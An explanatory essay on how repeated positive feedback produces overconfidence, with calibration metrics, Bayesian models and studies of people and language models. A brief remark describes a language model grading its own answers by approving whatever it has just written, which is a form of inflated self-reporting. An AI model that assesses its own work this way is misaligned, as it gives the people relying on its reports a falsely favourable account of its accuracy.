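# Overconfidence in one's own work: how repeated positive feedback produces it and what reduces it

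## What is overconfidence in one's own work, and how is it measured?

Overconfidence in one's own work is the amount by which a person's or machine's confidence that its work is right exceeds the rate at which it is right. It can be measured whenever the person or machine produces something, such as an answer, a forecast or a finished job, and can estimate the probability that it is correct. Psychologists have measured overconfidence since the 1950s, mostly with quiz questions. Computer scientists now use much the same arithmetic to measure it in language models, the text-generating programs behind chat assistants.

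Suppose a translator named Ines has been praised by her clients for months. She says that any given passage of hers is 90% likely to be error-free. A reviser who has never met the clients checks the passages and finds that 70% are error-free. Her overconfidence is her confidence minus her accuracy, or 20 percentage points.

The clients' praise is a *verdict*, a signal that a piece of work is good or bad, and it can be wrong. Suppose the clients praise every clean passage and two in three of the faulty ones. Then Ines hears praise for 70% + (2/3 × 30%) = 90% of what she delivers, which is the figure she quotes. The *false praise rate*, f, is the share of faulty work that receives praise, here 2/3. Ines's estimate matches her clients' verdicts exactly, so only a better check can reveal the gap between the 90% she quotes and the 70% that is clean. The accuracy of any figure for overconfidence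 therefore depends on the accuracy of the check used to calculate it.

### Three translators, ten passages

A judge is *calibrated* when their confidence matches their accuracy. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the usual definition, under which 80% of the statements that a calibrated judge assigns a probability of .8 turn out true in the long run. If only 70% turn out true, the judge is overconfident, and if 95% do, the judge is underconfident. *Discrimination* is a separate measure of how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level.

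The table sets Ines beside two colleagues, Tom and Vera. Each translates ten passages and gets the first seven right.

| | Ines | Tom | Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, passages 1–4 (right) | 95% | 70% | 93% |
| Confidence, passages 5–7 (right) | 85% | 70% | 93% |
| Confidence, passage 8 (wrong) | 95% | 70% | 83% |
| Confidence, passages 9–10 (wrong) | 85% | 70% | 83% |
| Mean confidence | 90% | 70% | 90% |
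| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Overconfidence | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Ines gave 95% confidence to five passages and got four right (a distance of 0.15), and gave 85% to five more and got three right (0.25). The groups are the same size, so the ECE is 0.20.

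The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. A right answer at 95% confidence adds only 0.0025 to Ines's total, while her wrong answer at 95% adds 0.9025. Her ten terms add up to 2.425, and dividing by ten gives a score of about 0.24.

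*AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Ines's seven right and three wrong passages make 21 pairs. The right passage has higher confidence in 8 pairs, the wrong one does in 3, and the two tie in 10, so her AUROC is (8 + 5)/21 = 0.62, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Tom is calibrated, but his numbers don't help anyone decide which passages to recheck. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses this case, a model that always reports 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time, to show that calibration guarantees nothing about individual answers. Vera's numbers are as inflated as Ines's on average, but they are useful for choosing what to recheck, because she gives every clean passage a higher number than every faulty one. AUROC doesn't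 measure her inflation because it depends only on the order of the numbers.

It looks odd that Tom and Vera get the same Brier score. The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out a way to split the score, which Lichtenstein and colleagues set out: a term for the judge's accuracy (c(1 − c), where c is the proportion right), plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination. For all three translators the accuracy term is 0.21. Tom has no penalty and no credit. Vera has a penalty of 0.21 and a credit of 0.21. But someone who knew Vera's record could read her 93% as "certainly right" and her 83% as "certainly wrong", and would then have a perfect forecaster, whereas no such relabelling helps with Tom. (Temperature scaling, a common repair for language models, also changes the numbers and leaves their order alone.)

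ECE depends on how the analyst groups the answers. Vera's ECE drops from 0.30 to 0.20 if all confidence levels from 80% to 100% go into one group. Ten answers is also a very small sample. A translator whose 90% confidence was perfectly calibrated would still get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time.

### Three errors under one name

Researchers have used "overconfidence" for different mistakes, and *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three. *Overestimation* is rating one's own performance above what it was, as when a student who got three of ten quiz items right believes she got five. *Overplacement* is ranking oneself too high against other people. *Overprecision* is being too sure of one's estimates, whether they are too high or too low. For example, when people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain a true number, such as the length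 of the Nile, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

A person can be overconfident in one way and underconfident in another at the same time. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, give the example of someone who is sure they scored below 60% on an exam and came last, but who actually scored 75%, around the class average. That person underestimates, underplaces and is overprecise.

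Overconfidence in one's own work is overestimation. When people rate their confidence in one answer at a time, it is also overprecision, and no analysis can separate the two. For example, someone who is asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and is too sure of "liqueur", both overrates their performance on that item and holds a belief too firmly. Nobody can be too sure of having answered wrongly, because they would switch answers. Moore and Healy found that roughly 74% of studies of overestimation used this item-by-item format. Overplacement, which is ranking oneself too high relative to others, often runs in the opposite direction to overestimation. Across the 18 quizzes in Moore and Healy's own experiment, people tended to rank themselves too low on the quizzes where they most overestimated their scores (a correlation of −.64).

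### Reading confidence from people and from models

The simplest way to measure overconfidence in people is to ask them, after each answer, for the percentage chance that it is right. For quantities, researchers ask for a range, and people appear more overconfident. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, 20 to 50% of true values fell outside ranges that were supposed to contain 98% of them. Moore and Healy asked participants to divide 100% among the eleven possible scores on a ten-item quiz, and paid them using a proper scoring rule, under which people can expect to earn the most by reporting what they actually believe.

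A bet can measure confidence without asking for a number. Levy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2015), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, ran a double-or-quits game with 410 people who solved anagrams. After passing an easy training level, a player could leave with €10 or try a harder level that paid €14 for success and €4 for failure. A player who cares only about average winnings, and considers only that level, should go on if she thinks her chance of success, p, is above 60%, because 14p + 4(1 − p) then exceeds 10. Of the players who passed training, 91% of those in the top third of ability went on, as did 54% of those in the bottom third. The weakness of bets is that they also reflect players' taste for risk.

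Researchers can measure a language model's confidence using a signal that people lack, the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The model generates text in small units called tokens and assigns each a probability, and researchers combine these into a probability for the whole answer, usually as a geometric mean so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this is more objective than asking the model how confident it is. The study held fixed the answers of five open models on four sets of questions, 20 combinations in all, and varied only the text before the answer. After the bare question, the mean probability was .149 and fell below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, which indicates underconfidence. After the prompt that had originally asked for an answer and a confidence figure, the mean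 was .732 and exceeded accuracy in all 20, which indicates overconfidence. The text also changed how well the probabilities ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, with mean AUROC rising from .568 after the bare question to .757 after the original prompt.

Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, as they would a person. In Kim and Kang's comparison, the stated percentages reached an AUROC of .702, so they carried real information about whether the answers were right. Smaller models can do far worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that, when simply asked for a percentage, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

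Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes the intuition that a confident model gives stable answers. But a model can also make the same mistake every time. Some work combines methods. For example, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the majority answer from several attempts, usually four, and averages the confidence percentages that the model stated on the attempts that gave that answer.

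Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own output than when the user supplies the same answer. They also checked the public documents for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any, though they offer this as an illustration and not a full survey.

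### When the gap is an artefact

Ines's 20 points may owe nothing to her clients. People know their own performance imperfectly, and a sensible person with only a vague impression of how a test went will lean on what she expected beforehand. Moore and Healy built this into a Bayesian model, one in which beliefs change by the rules of probability. Before a ten-item quiz a person expects a score of m. Afterwards she has a gut feeling y, which is right on average but noisy. Her best estimate of her score is

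$$w\,m + (1 - w)\,y$$

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the noise. Let m be 5 and w be 0.2. People who really scored 1 will on average guess 1.8, and people who scored 9 will guess 8.2. Hard quizzes produce overestimation and easy ones underestimation, a pattern that psychologists call the *hard–easy effect*, and nobody has reasoned badly. The estimate is the best one available to the person making it. It looks biased only to the experimenter, who has seen the true score.

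The experiment supported this. On hard quizzes, the 82 participants averaged 0.71 but believed they had scored 1.50. On easy ones, they averaged 8.86 and believed they had scored 8.64. They had expected about 5.4 beforehand, so the implied w is roughly 0.17 for hard quizzes and 0.06 for easy ones. That fits Moore and Healy's suggestion that people are better at judging how they did when the questions are easy. Prims and Moore found the same reversal when they varied how close a guess had to be to count as correct. Their participants guessed the weights of ten people from photographs, and had to be within 40 pounds in one group and within 3 pounds in the other. The 3-pound group overestimated its score by 1.35 points, and the 40-pound group underestimated its score by 1.93.

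Some of the measured overconfidence may come from the way it is measured. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, criticized the standard two-option quiz. Its confidence scale runs from 50% to 100%, so a group that gets half the items right can't look underconfident, and a group that gets them all right can't look overconfident. Overconfidence is also calculated as mean confidence minus accuracy, so when chance lowers measured accuracy, measured overconfidence rises by the same amount. When they corrected their own laboratory's data for both problems, the slope linking overconfidence to accuracy shrank from −.63 to −.20. They also found that mean confidence was .73 whether experimenters picked the questions or drew them at random from a natural set such as all countries, but accuracy was .64 in the picked sets and .72 in the random ones,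 so overconfidence fell from .09 to .01 with random selection. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, argued that noisy judgments can look underconfident or overconfident depending on which variable the analyst conditions on.

This makes a raw gap on difficult work weak evidence about the effect of praise, but I wouldn't conclude that overconfidence doesn't exist. Moore and Healy's model does not predict overprecision, yet their participants showed it on easy, medium and hard quizzes. The ranges they were 90.5% confident in contained the actual score only 73.1% of the time. A better test would keep the difficulty constant and vary the feedback, for example by having Ines translate comparable passages with and without praise from her clients.

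### Two senses of compounding

The claim that overconfidence "compounds" under repeated praise can mean that the gap between estimated and actual accuracy widens. For example, Ines estimates her accuracy at 75% in January and 90% in June, but is right 70% of the time throughout. It can also mean that the gap stays the same while she becomes surer of the wrong figure. Suppose she estimates her accuracy at 90% because she has had praise for 9 jobs out of 10, or for 900 out of 1,000. An honest reviser then checks ten more jobs and passes seven. If Ines simply pools all the verdicts, the shorter record falls to 16 out of 20, or 80%, which removes half the error. The longer record becomes 907 out of 1,010, which is still about 90%.

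There is some evidence for both a widening gap and a hardening belief, but it is inconclusive. Levy-Garboua and colleagues report that their players learned to be overconfident faster than they learned their true ability. This is consistent with a widening gap, but the anagrams were also getting harder, and the hard–easy effect alone would widen it. In the first study by Prims and Moore, older participants held more precise beliefs (a correlation of .16 with age) but did not overestimate their scores any more than younger ones did. That is closer to a hardening belief, though the correlation is small, the study compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time, and the pattern did not appear when participants gave ranges.

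Mean confidence minus accuracy shows whether overconfidence has grown, but not whether it has become harder to correct. To measure that, a researcher has to ask Ines for a range around her 90% estimate, or show her a few real failures and see how far the estimate moves.

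## How much should repeated success raise confidence?

A run of successes is evidence of skill, so it should raise confidence. How much depends on what produced the successes and who counted them. Suppose the reviser who found Ines's errors also checks every job delivered by a newcomer, Karim, and never makes a mistake in checking. His first 20 jobs all pass.

### Twenty clean jobs

The *rule of succession*, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives the probability that Karim's next job will pass if he started with no idea of his own accuracy. He treats every accuracy a between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand, which statisticians call a uniform prior. He then gives each value of a more or less weight according to how well it predicts his record of s successes in n jobs. The average of a, with those weights, is

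$$\frac{\int_0^1 a^{s+1}(1-a)^{n-s}\,da}{\int_0^1 a^{s}(1-a)^{n-s}\,da} = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For 20 successes out of 20, it gives 21/22, or about 95%. The early successes raise the estimate most. Five clean jobs take Karim's estimate from 50% to 86%, and the next fifteen add only another ten points. If job 21 fails, the estimate drops to 91%.

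Even with an estimated success rate of 95%, Karim's true failure rate could be well above 5%. A translator who fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of 20 clean jobs in a row (0.86 to the power of 20), so Karim can't exclude failure rates up to about 14% at the usual 95% level. The *rule of three* approximates this limit as 3/n after n successes and no failures, because the chance of a clean record at failure rate q is about e^(−qn), which falls to 5% when qn is about 3. Karim would need about 300 clean jobs to exclude a failure rate above 1%.

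Karim's confidence after 20 clean jobs should also depend on his starting estimate. If he knows that newcomers in his trade get about 70% of jobs right, and counts that as equivalent to ten jobs (seven passes and three failures), his estimate rises to 27/30, or 90%.

His 95% confidence may still be too high if his real accuracy is 88% and he has been a little lucky. Like the quiz-takers in Moore and Healy's model, he could be overconfident without having reasoned badly. Repeated success is a less reliable guide to his accuracy when the verdicts on his work are wrong, missing, or all from the same source.

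### When some of the praise is false

Karim moves on to technical manuals, which he gets right only 60% of the time, and he delivers them straight to clients. The clients praise every sound manual and half of the faulty ones. With accuracy a and false praise rate f, the share of his work that earns praise is

$$r = a + (1-a)f = 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

The table shows his estimated accuracy if he takes the praise at face value and applies the rule of succession to it. The standard deviation measures how uncertain he still is about his accuracy.

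| Verdicts | Praise | Estimated accuracy | Standard deviation | Estimate minus true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.50 | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.013 | 0.20 |

The gap grows at first, partly because Karim began below his true accuracy, and then levels off at (1 − a)f, or 0.20, but his certainty keeps growing. After ten verdicts, the true figure of 0.60 is a little over one standard deviation from his estimate, so he would still take it seriously. After 1,000, it is about 16 standard deviations away, and he would dismiss it. The gap would keep widening only if something else changed, such as his clients becoming more lenient, his work getting worse, or Karim starting to give praise more weight than criticism.

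False praise inflates the apparent success rate most for people whose work is weakest. If half of wrong jobs are praised anyway (f = 0.5), a translator who is right 30% of the time hears praise for 65% of jobs, while one who is right 90% of the time hears it for 95%. This pattern looks like the hard–easy effect but has a different cause.

Praise does carry some information about a single manual. Before the client replies, the odds that the manual is sound are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Praise multiplies the odds by 1/f, which here is 2, because a sound manual is twice as likely to earn praise as a faulty one. The odds become 3 to 1, so 75% of praised manuals are sound. At f = 1 the multiplier is 1. Clients who praise everything provide no information about the manual or about Karim, and after 1,000 such verdicts he ought to be exactly as confident as he was at the start. At face value they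 would take him to 99.9%. (A language model that grades its own answers comes close to this case if it approves whatever it has just written.)

If Karim knew f, he could undo the inflation:

$$a = \frac{r - f}{1 - f}$$

With r at 0.8 and f at 0.5, this gives the correct accuracy of 0.6. The estimate becomes less precise as f rises, because dividing by 1 − f magnifies chance error in r. To estimate an accuracy of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.05, he needs about 96 verdicts from a perfect reviser, 256 from clients with f = 0.5, and more than 1,500 from clients with f = 0.9.

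Karim can't work out f from praise alone, no matter how much he gets. A praise rate of 80% fits both a translator who is right 80% of the time and has honest clients, and one who is always wrong and has clients with f = 0.8. If Karim treats every value of f as equally likely, as he did with his accuracy, even an endless series of verdicts, 80% of them praise, leaves him almost where he started, with an estimate of about 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.23. (For a praise rate r, the weight on each accuracy a from 0 to r is proportional to 1/(1 − a), so the average is 1 + r/ln(1 − r).)

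Karim would learn far more from a small, honest check. He could pay the reviser to reread 40 of the manuals that clients praised. If 30 are sound, he can estimate that 75% of his praised work is sound. Since clients praise 80% of his work, including everything he gets right, his estimated accuracy is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.05.

This assumes that clients never criticize sound work. If they criticize a tenth of it, Karim settles at 0.74 instead of 0.80, so harsh feedback can offset lenient feedback on average. But each piece of praise is then slightly weaker evidence about the manual being praised.

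### Near misses

Positive feedback can be wrong even when nobody is being lenient. Often the feedback is just the outcome, such as a roof that holds or a customer who doesn't call to complain. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a *near miss* as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. Counting near misses as successes can greatly change people's estimates.

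Suppose one in five of a roofer's jobs has a serious flaw, and only one in ten of those flaws ever causes visible trouble. Then 2% of his jobs go visibly wrong, and he has a 36% chance of completing 50 jobs without visible trouble. If he does, the rule of succession estimates his success rate at 98%. But about nine of the 50 roofs will have a serious flaw, and counting those as failures lowers the estimate to 81%. In the false-praise model, his accuracy is 0.8 and his f is 0.9.

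Dillon and Tinsley tested whether people count near misses this way. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The near-miss manager and the successful manager got similar ratings, and the failed manager's ratings differed significantly from both. In further experiments, people who had information about near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. In one of these experiments, both groups received the same failure data, but only one group also received a paragraph about near misses.

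Some of that extra boldness could be reasonable. Suppose the roofer thinks it equally likely that flaws cause trouble half the time or a tenth of the time. One harmless flaw should shift him to odds of 1.8 to 1 in favour of a tenth (0.9/0.5). But it should also raise his estimate of how often his work has flaws. Dillon and Tinsley considered this sort of Bayesian updating as an explanation, but their analysis suggested that people *felt* less at risk after a near miss without necessarily lowering the probability of failure they would calculate. If so, asking people for a percentage can miss the effect, because their answer may stay the same while their choices become riskier.

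Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise.

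People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal*, a study of 298 people recruited online, developed a ten-item scale for this tendency and used it to predict how they responded to a near-miss scenario. Organizations may be able to change how people interpret near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that people at NASA recognized near misses more often when leaders stressed a project's significance and emphasized safety more relative to goals such as efficiency.

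The roofer can't correct for near misses using his complaints file alone. He needs to inspect roofs for flaws, whether or not they leak, and estimate how often a flaw leads to damage.

### The people a selector never sees

People can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate feedback if it covers only part of their work. In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people are so confident in their own judgment when research had found that both experts and nonexperts often judge poorly. They focused on judgments that lead to a choice between actions, such as hiring one applicant and rejecting another.

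Ruth, a hypothetical recruiter, has no skill at choosing applicants. Of her 1,000 applicants, 700 would do well in the job, and she hires 200 based on something irrelevant, such as their handshake. Paul, a recruiter at another firm, has some skill but a weaker pool of applicants.

| | Ruth | Ruth, if her firm trains its hires | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would succeed without training | 700 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
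| Hires who succeed | 140 of 200 (70%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Rejected applicants who would have succeeded without training | 560 of 800 (70%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 280 of 800 (35%) |

Paul judges applicants better than Ruth but has the worse record. Ruth sees only the middle row, in which most of her choices turn out well. The people she turned down were just as good, as the bottom row shows, but she can't see this because they went to work somewhere else.

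Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review of research on judgment and choice, summarized three features of such a task that can produce success without skill. The first is the *base rate*, the share of all applicants who would succeed anyway. The second is the *selection ratio*, the share of applicants who get the job. If Paul's firm had to fill 600 posts from his 1,000 applicants, even a perfect selector could make only 400 good hires, a success rate of 67%, below Ruth's 70%. The third is the *treatment effect*, by which acting on a judgment helps it come true. Ruth's firm trains the people she picks, which raises her success rate to 80% without any improvement in her picking.

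Einhorn and Hogarth's 1978 model combined these features with different levels of real judgmental skill, and showed that people could learn and maintain overconfidence in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions. The model shows how this could happen but not how often it does, which depends on base rates and selection ratios in real jobs. Einhorn and Hogarth treated the prevalence of such biases outside the laboratory as an open question.

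A calibration test that used only Ruth's hires would miss her overconfidence. If she says that each person she hires has a 70% chance of doing well, she is perfectly calibrated. Her mistake is to think that 70% of her decisions, including rejections, are right. She was right to hire 140 people and to reject the 240 who would have failed, so 380 of her 1,000 decisions, or 38%, were good.

Memory probably makes this worse. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments with simulated opinion polls in which people remembered outcomes as counts rather than proportions. Working out a proportion requires attention to the cases where the event didn't happen. Ruth can easily recall her good hires, and their number can only grow, even if her success rate falls.

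For a fair comparison, she would have to hire a random sample of the applicants she wants to reject and train them like everyone else. Without that, their success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so her untrained hires could be anywhere from 70 points better to 30 points worse. Tracking down the rejected applicants later wouldn't be enough if her own hires had been through the training. She would compare her hires' 80% with the rejected applicants' 70% and credit herself with ten points that came from the training.

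Such experiments require a sacrifice, which may be why people seldom run them. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives those customers better service. If good service brings larger tips, his predictions come true whether or not he can read customers. To find out whether he can, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well. If his judgment turns out to be good, the test will have cost him tips. Einhorn and Hogarth doubted that people who understood this dilemma would always choose to run the test.

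### Confidence before any verdict

Misplaced confidence can come from consistent evidence as well as from success. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky called great confidence in highly fallible judgments the *illusion of validity*, a phrase Einhorn and Hogarth used in the subtitle of their 1978 paper, *Persistence of the Illusion of Validity*. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people feel sure of a prediction when it fits the evidence well, and that evidence seems to fit best when it all points the same way. For example, people predict a B average more confidently from two B grades than from an A and a C.

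Consistent evidence can be worth less, though, because two sources that always agree partly repeat each other. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They told them that all the tests predicted grades equally well, that the tests in one pair were highly correlated, and that those in the other pair were uncorrelated. People were more confident when they used the correlated pair, although the uncorrelated pair allows better predictions. If each test has a correlation of ρ with grades and the two tests have a correlation of c with each other, the best combination of them has a correlation with grades of

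$$R = \sqrt{\frac{2\rho^2}{1+c}}$$

For ρ = 0.4, R is 0.57 when the tests are uncorrelated and 0.42 when c is 0.8.

Kahneman and Tversky's participants got no feedback on their predictions, so the experiment is evidence about where confidence starts, not how praise changes it. But the statistics of overlapping evidence apply to praise too. Karim's clients may read each other's reviews, or all send him the same kind of manual, so their verdicts may be correlated. If each pair of verdicts has a correlation of c, n verdicts carry only as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With c at just 0.1, 100 verdicts count as about nine, and no number of verdicts counts as more than ten. A learner who allowed for this would stay roughly as uncertain as the ten-verdict row of Karim's table shows, however long his record grew. To do that, he would need to know how his clients form their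 opinions.

People may make overconfident predictions even when they know how inaccurate their predictions tend to be. Kahneman and Tversky describe experienced Israeli army officers who assessed candidates over several days and then predicted the final grades of the successful ones in officer school. The officers knew of research that put the correlation between their predictions and the results at only .20 to .40. With a correlation of .30, a candidate who looks two standard deviations above average should get a prediction only 0.6 standard deviations above average. Yet in over 200 cases, the officers' predictions were spread almost exactly as widely as the real grades, except that they predicted fewer failures than occurred.

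### Kind and wicked learning environments

Hogarth later grouped many of these distortions under a distinction between *kind* and *wicked* learning environments. Feedback in a kind environment is accurate and plentiful and links each outcome to the judgment it should test, while feedback in a wicked one is poor, misleading or missing. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes his example of a kind environment, a meteorologist who soon learns whether her forecasts were accurate, and contrasts her with an emergency room physician.

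Wicked feedback can be prompt and look perfect. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) retell a story about a New York doctor in the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He felt patients' tongues, and his predictions always came true because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. Each new case seemed to confirm his skill. To find out that he was spreading the disease, he would have needed to compare these patients with others whose tongues he had not touched.

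Hogarth and colleagues call an environment kind if the setting in which a person learns matches the setting in which they apply the lesson, apart from random noise, and wicked if the two differ systematically. Ruth's missing applicants and her trained hires are both examples of mismatch. A mismatch can also arise when the work changes and the person judging it doesn't notice. Karim's 20 clean jobs were evidence about the texts he translated then, but a poor guide to technical manuals.

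More experience reduces random noise, but Hogarth and colleagues point out that larger samples may not help when the mismatch is systematic. In Karim's table, for example, 990 more verdicts left him further from the truth and more confident. Hogarth and colleagues also say it is unclear how people should correct for missing observations, even when they know some are missing. Before any experiment, Ruth can justify only a range of −30 to +70 points, which is too wide to be much use.

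Slow feedback can look like success. Suppose 30% of a builder's roofs will leak, each exactly a year after he finishes it. After twelve months he has finished 120 roofs with no complaints, and the rule of succession gives a 99% chance (121/122) that his next roof will be sound. If he keeps building at the same pace, his apparent success rate will gradually fall toward the true 70%. But if the total number of roofs he has built doubles every year, half of them are always less than a year old, so half of his faulty roofs still look sound. That is a false praise rate of 0.5 for as long as the growth lasts, and his apparent success rate levels off at 85%. If he knows the delay, he can correct for this by counting only the roofs that are old enough to have leaked.

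Hogarth and colleagues describe kind environments as necessary for accurate intuitive judgment and suggest creating them deliberately. In earlier experiments, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch the outcomes of a simulated random process one after another. Participants then gave quite accurate and confident answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. Their confidence was justified because the simulation left nothing out.

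People can draw the wrong conclusion even from prompt and complete feedback. Kahneman and Tversky describe instructors at a flight school who praised every well-executed manoeuvre. The instructors, who saw the result of every flight immediately, noticed that pilots usually did worse after praise and concluded that praise was harmful. But an exceptionally good manoeuvre is partly luck, so the next one is likely to be worse whatever the instructor says. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. Kahneman and Tversky put the problem to psychology graduate students who had studied the effect, and none suggested it as the explanation. To test whether praise was harmful, the instructors would have had to withhold it after some excellent manoeuvres and compare those pilots' next attempts with those of the pilots they praised.

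## Do people weigh their successes more than their failures?

In many experiments, people learn more from good news than from bad. Someone who does this can stay overconfident even when all their feedback is accurate. Suppose Karim stops relying on his clients' praise and has the reviser check every technical manual he translates. The reviser's checks are accurate, and Karim still gets 60% of the manuals right. If he raises his confidence a lot when a manual passes and lowers it only a little when one fails, he will end up about as overconfident as his lenient clients made him.

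### Two learning rates

Psychologists use the term *reinforcement learning* for learning by trial and error from rewards, and they often model it with a simple rule. The learner has an estimate q of how often he succeeds. After each outcome he moves q part of the way toward 1 if he succeeded, or toward 0 if he failed. The fraction of the distance he moves is his *learning rate*. To model uneven learning, researchers give him two rates, g for good news and b for bad:

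$$\text{after a success: } q \to q + g(1-q) \qquad \text{after a failure: } q \to q - bq$$

Let Karim's rates be g = 0.3 and b = 0.1. If his estimate is 0.50, a pass raises it to 0.65 and a failure lowers it only to 0.45.

If p is his true success rate, the average change in q per manual is

$$p\,g(1-q) - (1-p)\,b\,q$$

The estimate comes to rest, on average, where this equals zero:

$$q = \frac{gp}{gp + b(1-p)}$$

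With p = 0.6, that is 0.18/0.22, or 0.82. Karim is overconfident by 22 percentage points, although nobody has told him anything false. The formula is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{g}{b} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Karim's true odds of success are 1.5 to 1, but he learns three times as fast from good news as from bad, so he acts as if they were 4.5 to 1. If he learned from both at the same rate, his estimated probability of success, q, would settle at the true probability, p.

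His overconfidence grows quickly and then levels off. Each verdict closes, on average, 22% of the remaining distance to 0.82, so if he starts at 0.50, he reaches about 0.79 after ten manuals. Growth levels off because the higher his estimate is, the less a pass raises it and the more a failure lowers it. Individual verdicts still move his estimate around 0.82, with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

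False praise inflates confidence most for people who do the worst work, but learning more from successes than from failures doesn't, because someone who always fails has no successes to overweight. At Karim's ratio of three to one, the gap between confidence and actual success rate is largest, at 27 percentage points, for someone who succeeds about 37% of the time, and falls to 6 points for someone who succeeds 90% of the time.

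With fixed learning rates, Karim never becomes harder to correct. If he began to treat passes and failures alike, his estimate would drift back to 0.60 within a few dozen manuals, however long his record was. If he instead keeps a running tally and counts each pass three times, he reaches the same 0.82 but becomes surer of it as the tally grows.

### From choices to confidence

In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) asked 20 people to choose repeatedly between two symbols and learn from the payouts which one was better. They then estimated each person's learning rates by finding the ones that best reproduced that person's choices. On average, the learning rate was higher for outcomes that were better than expected (g) than for outcomes that were worse (b). One way to express the difference is (g − b)/(g + b), which is 0.5 for Karim.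 It averaged 0.76 in the more biased half of the participants and 0.11 in the less biased half.

In a second experiment, another 20 people also saw what the symbol they had rejected would have paid. They learned more from good news about the symbol they chose and from bad news about the one they rejected, so they gave extra weight to evidence that they had chosen correctly. If they had simply responded more to good news, they would have learned more when the rejected symbol did well. A model with one learning rate for confirming news and another for disconfirming news explained their choices better than a model that separated good news from bad. It also did better than a model in which people tend to repeat their previous choice whatever happens, a habit that can look like uneven learning.

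These participants were learning how much symbols paid, not how accurate they themselves were. Palminteri and Lebreton (2022) review such tasks in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* and argue that the two are linked. They report that the same unevenness generally appears across contexts and species, and that it makes learners too optimistic about their chance of choosing correctly.

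Lebreton, Bacily and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning*, measured that optimism directly. In their second experiment, 18 people chose between pairs of symbols and, before seeing each outcome, stated the chance that they had picked the better symbol. Participants did best by answering honestly, because they played a lottery if its chance of winning was higher than their stated confidence, and otherwise won if their choice was correct. Some pairs offered gains, while others offered only losses to avoid. Participants saw both outcomes for some pairs and only the outcome of their choice for others.

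| Overconfidence, in percentage points | Saw only the chosen outcome | Saw both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking gains | 14.0 | 2.5 |
| Avoiding losses | 1.6 | −1.8 |

(The −1.8 follows from the other three figures and the overall average of 4.1.)

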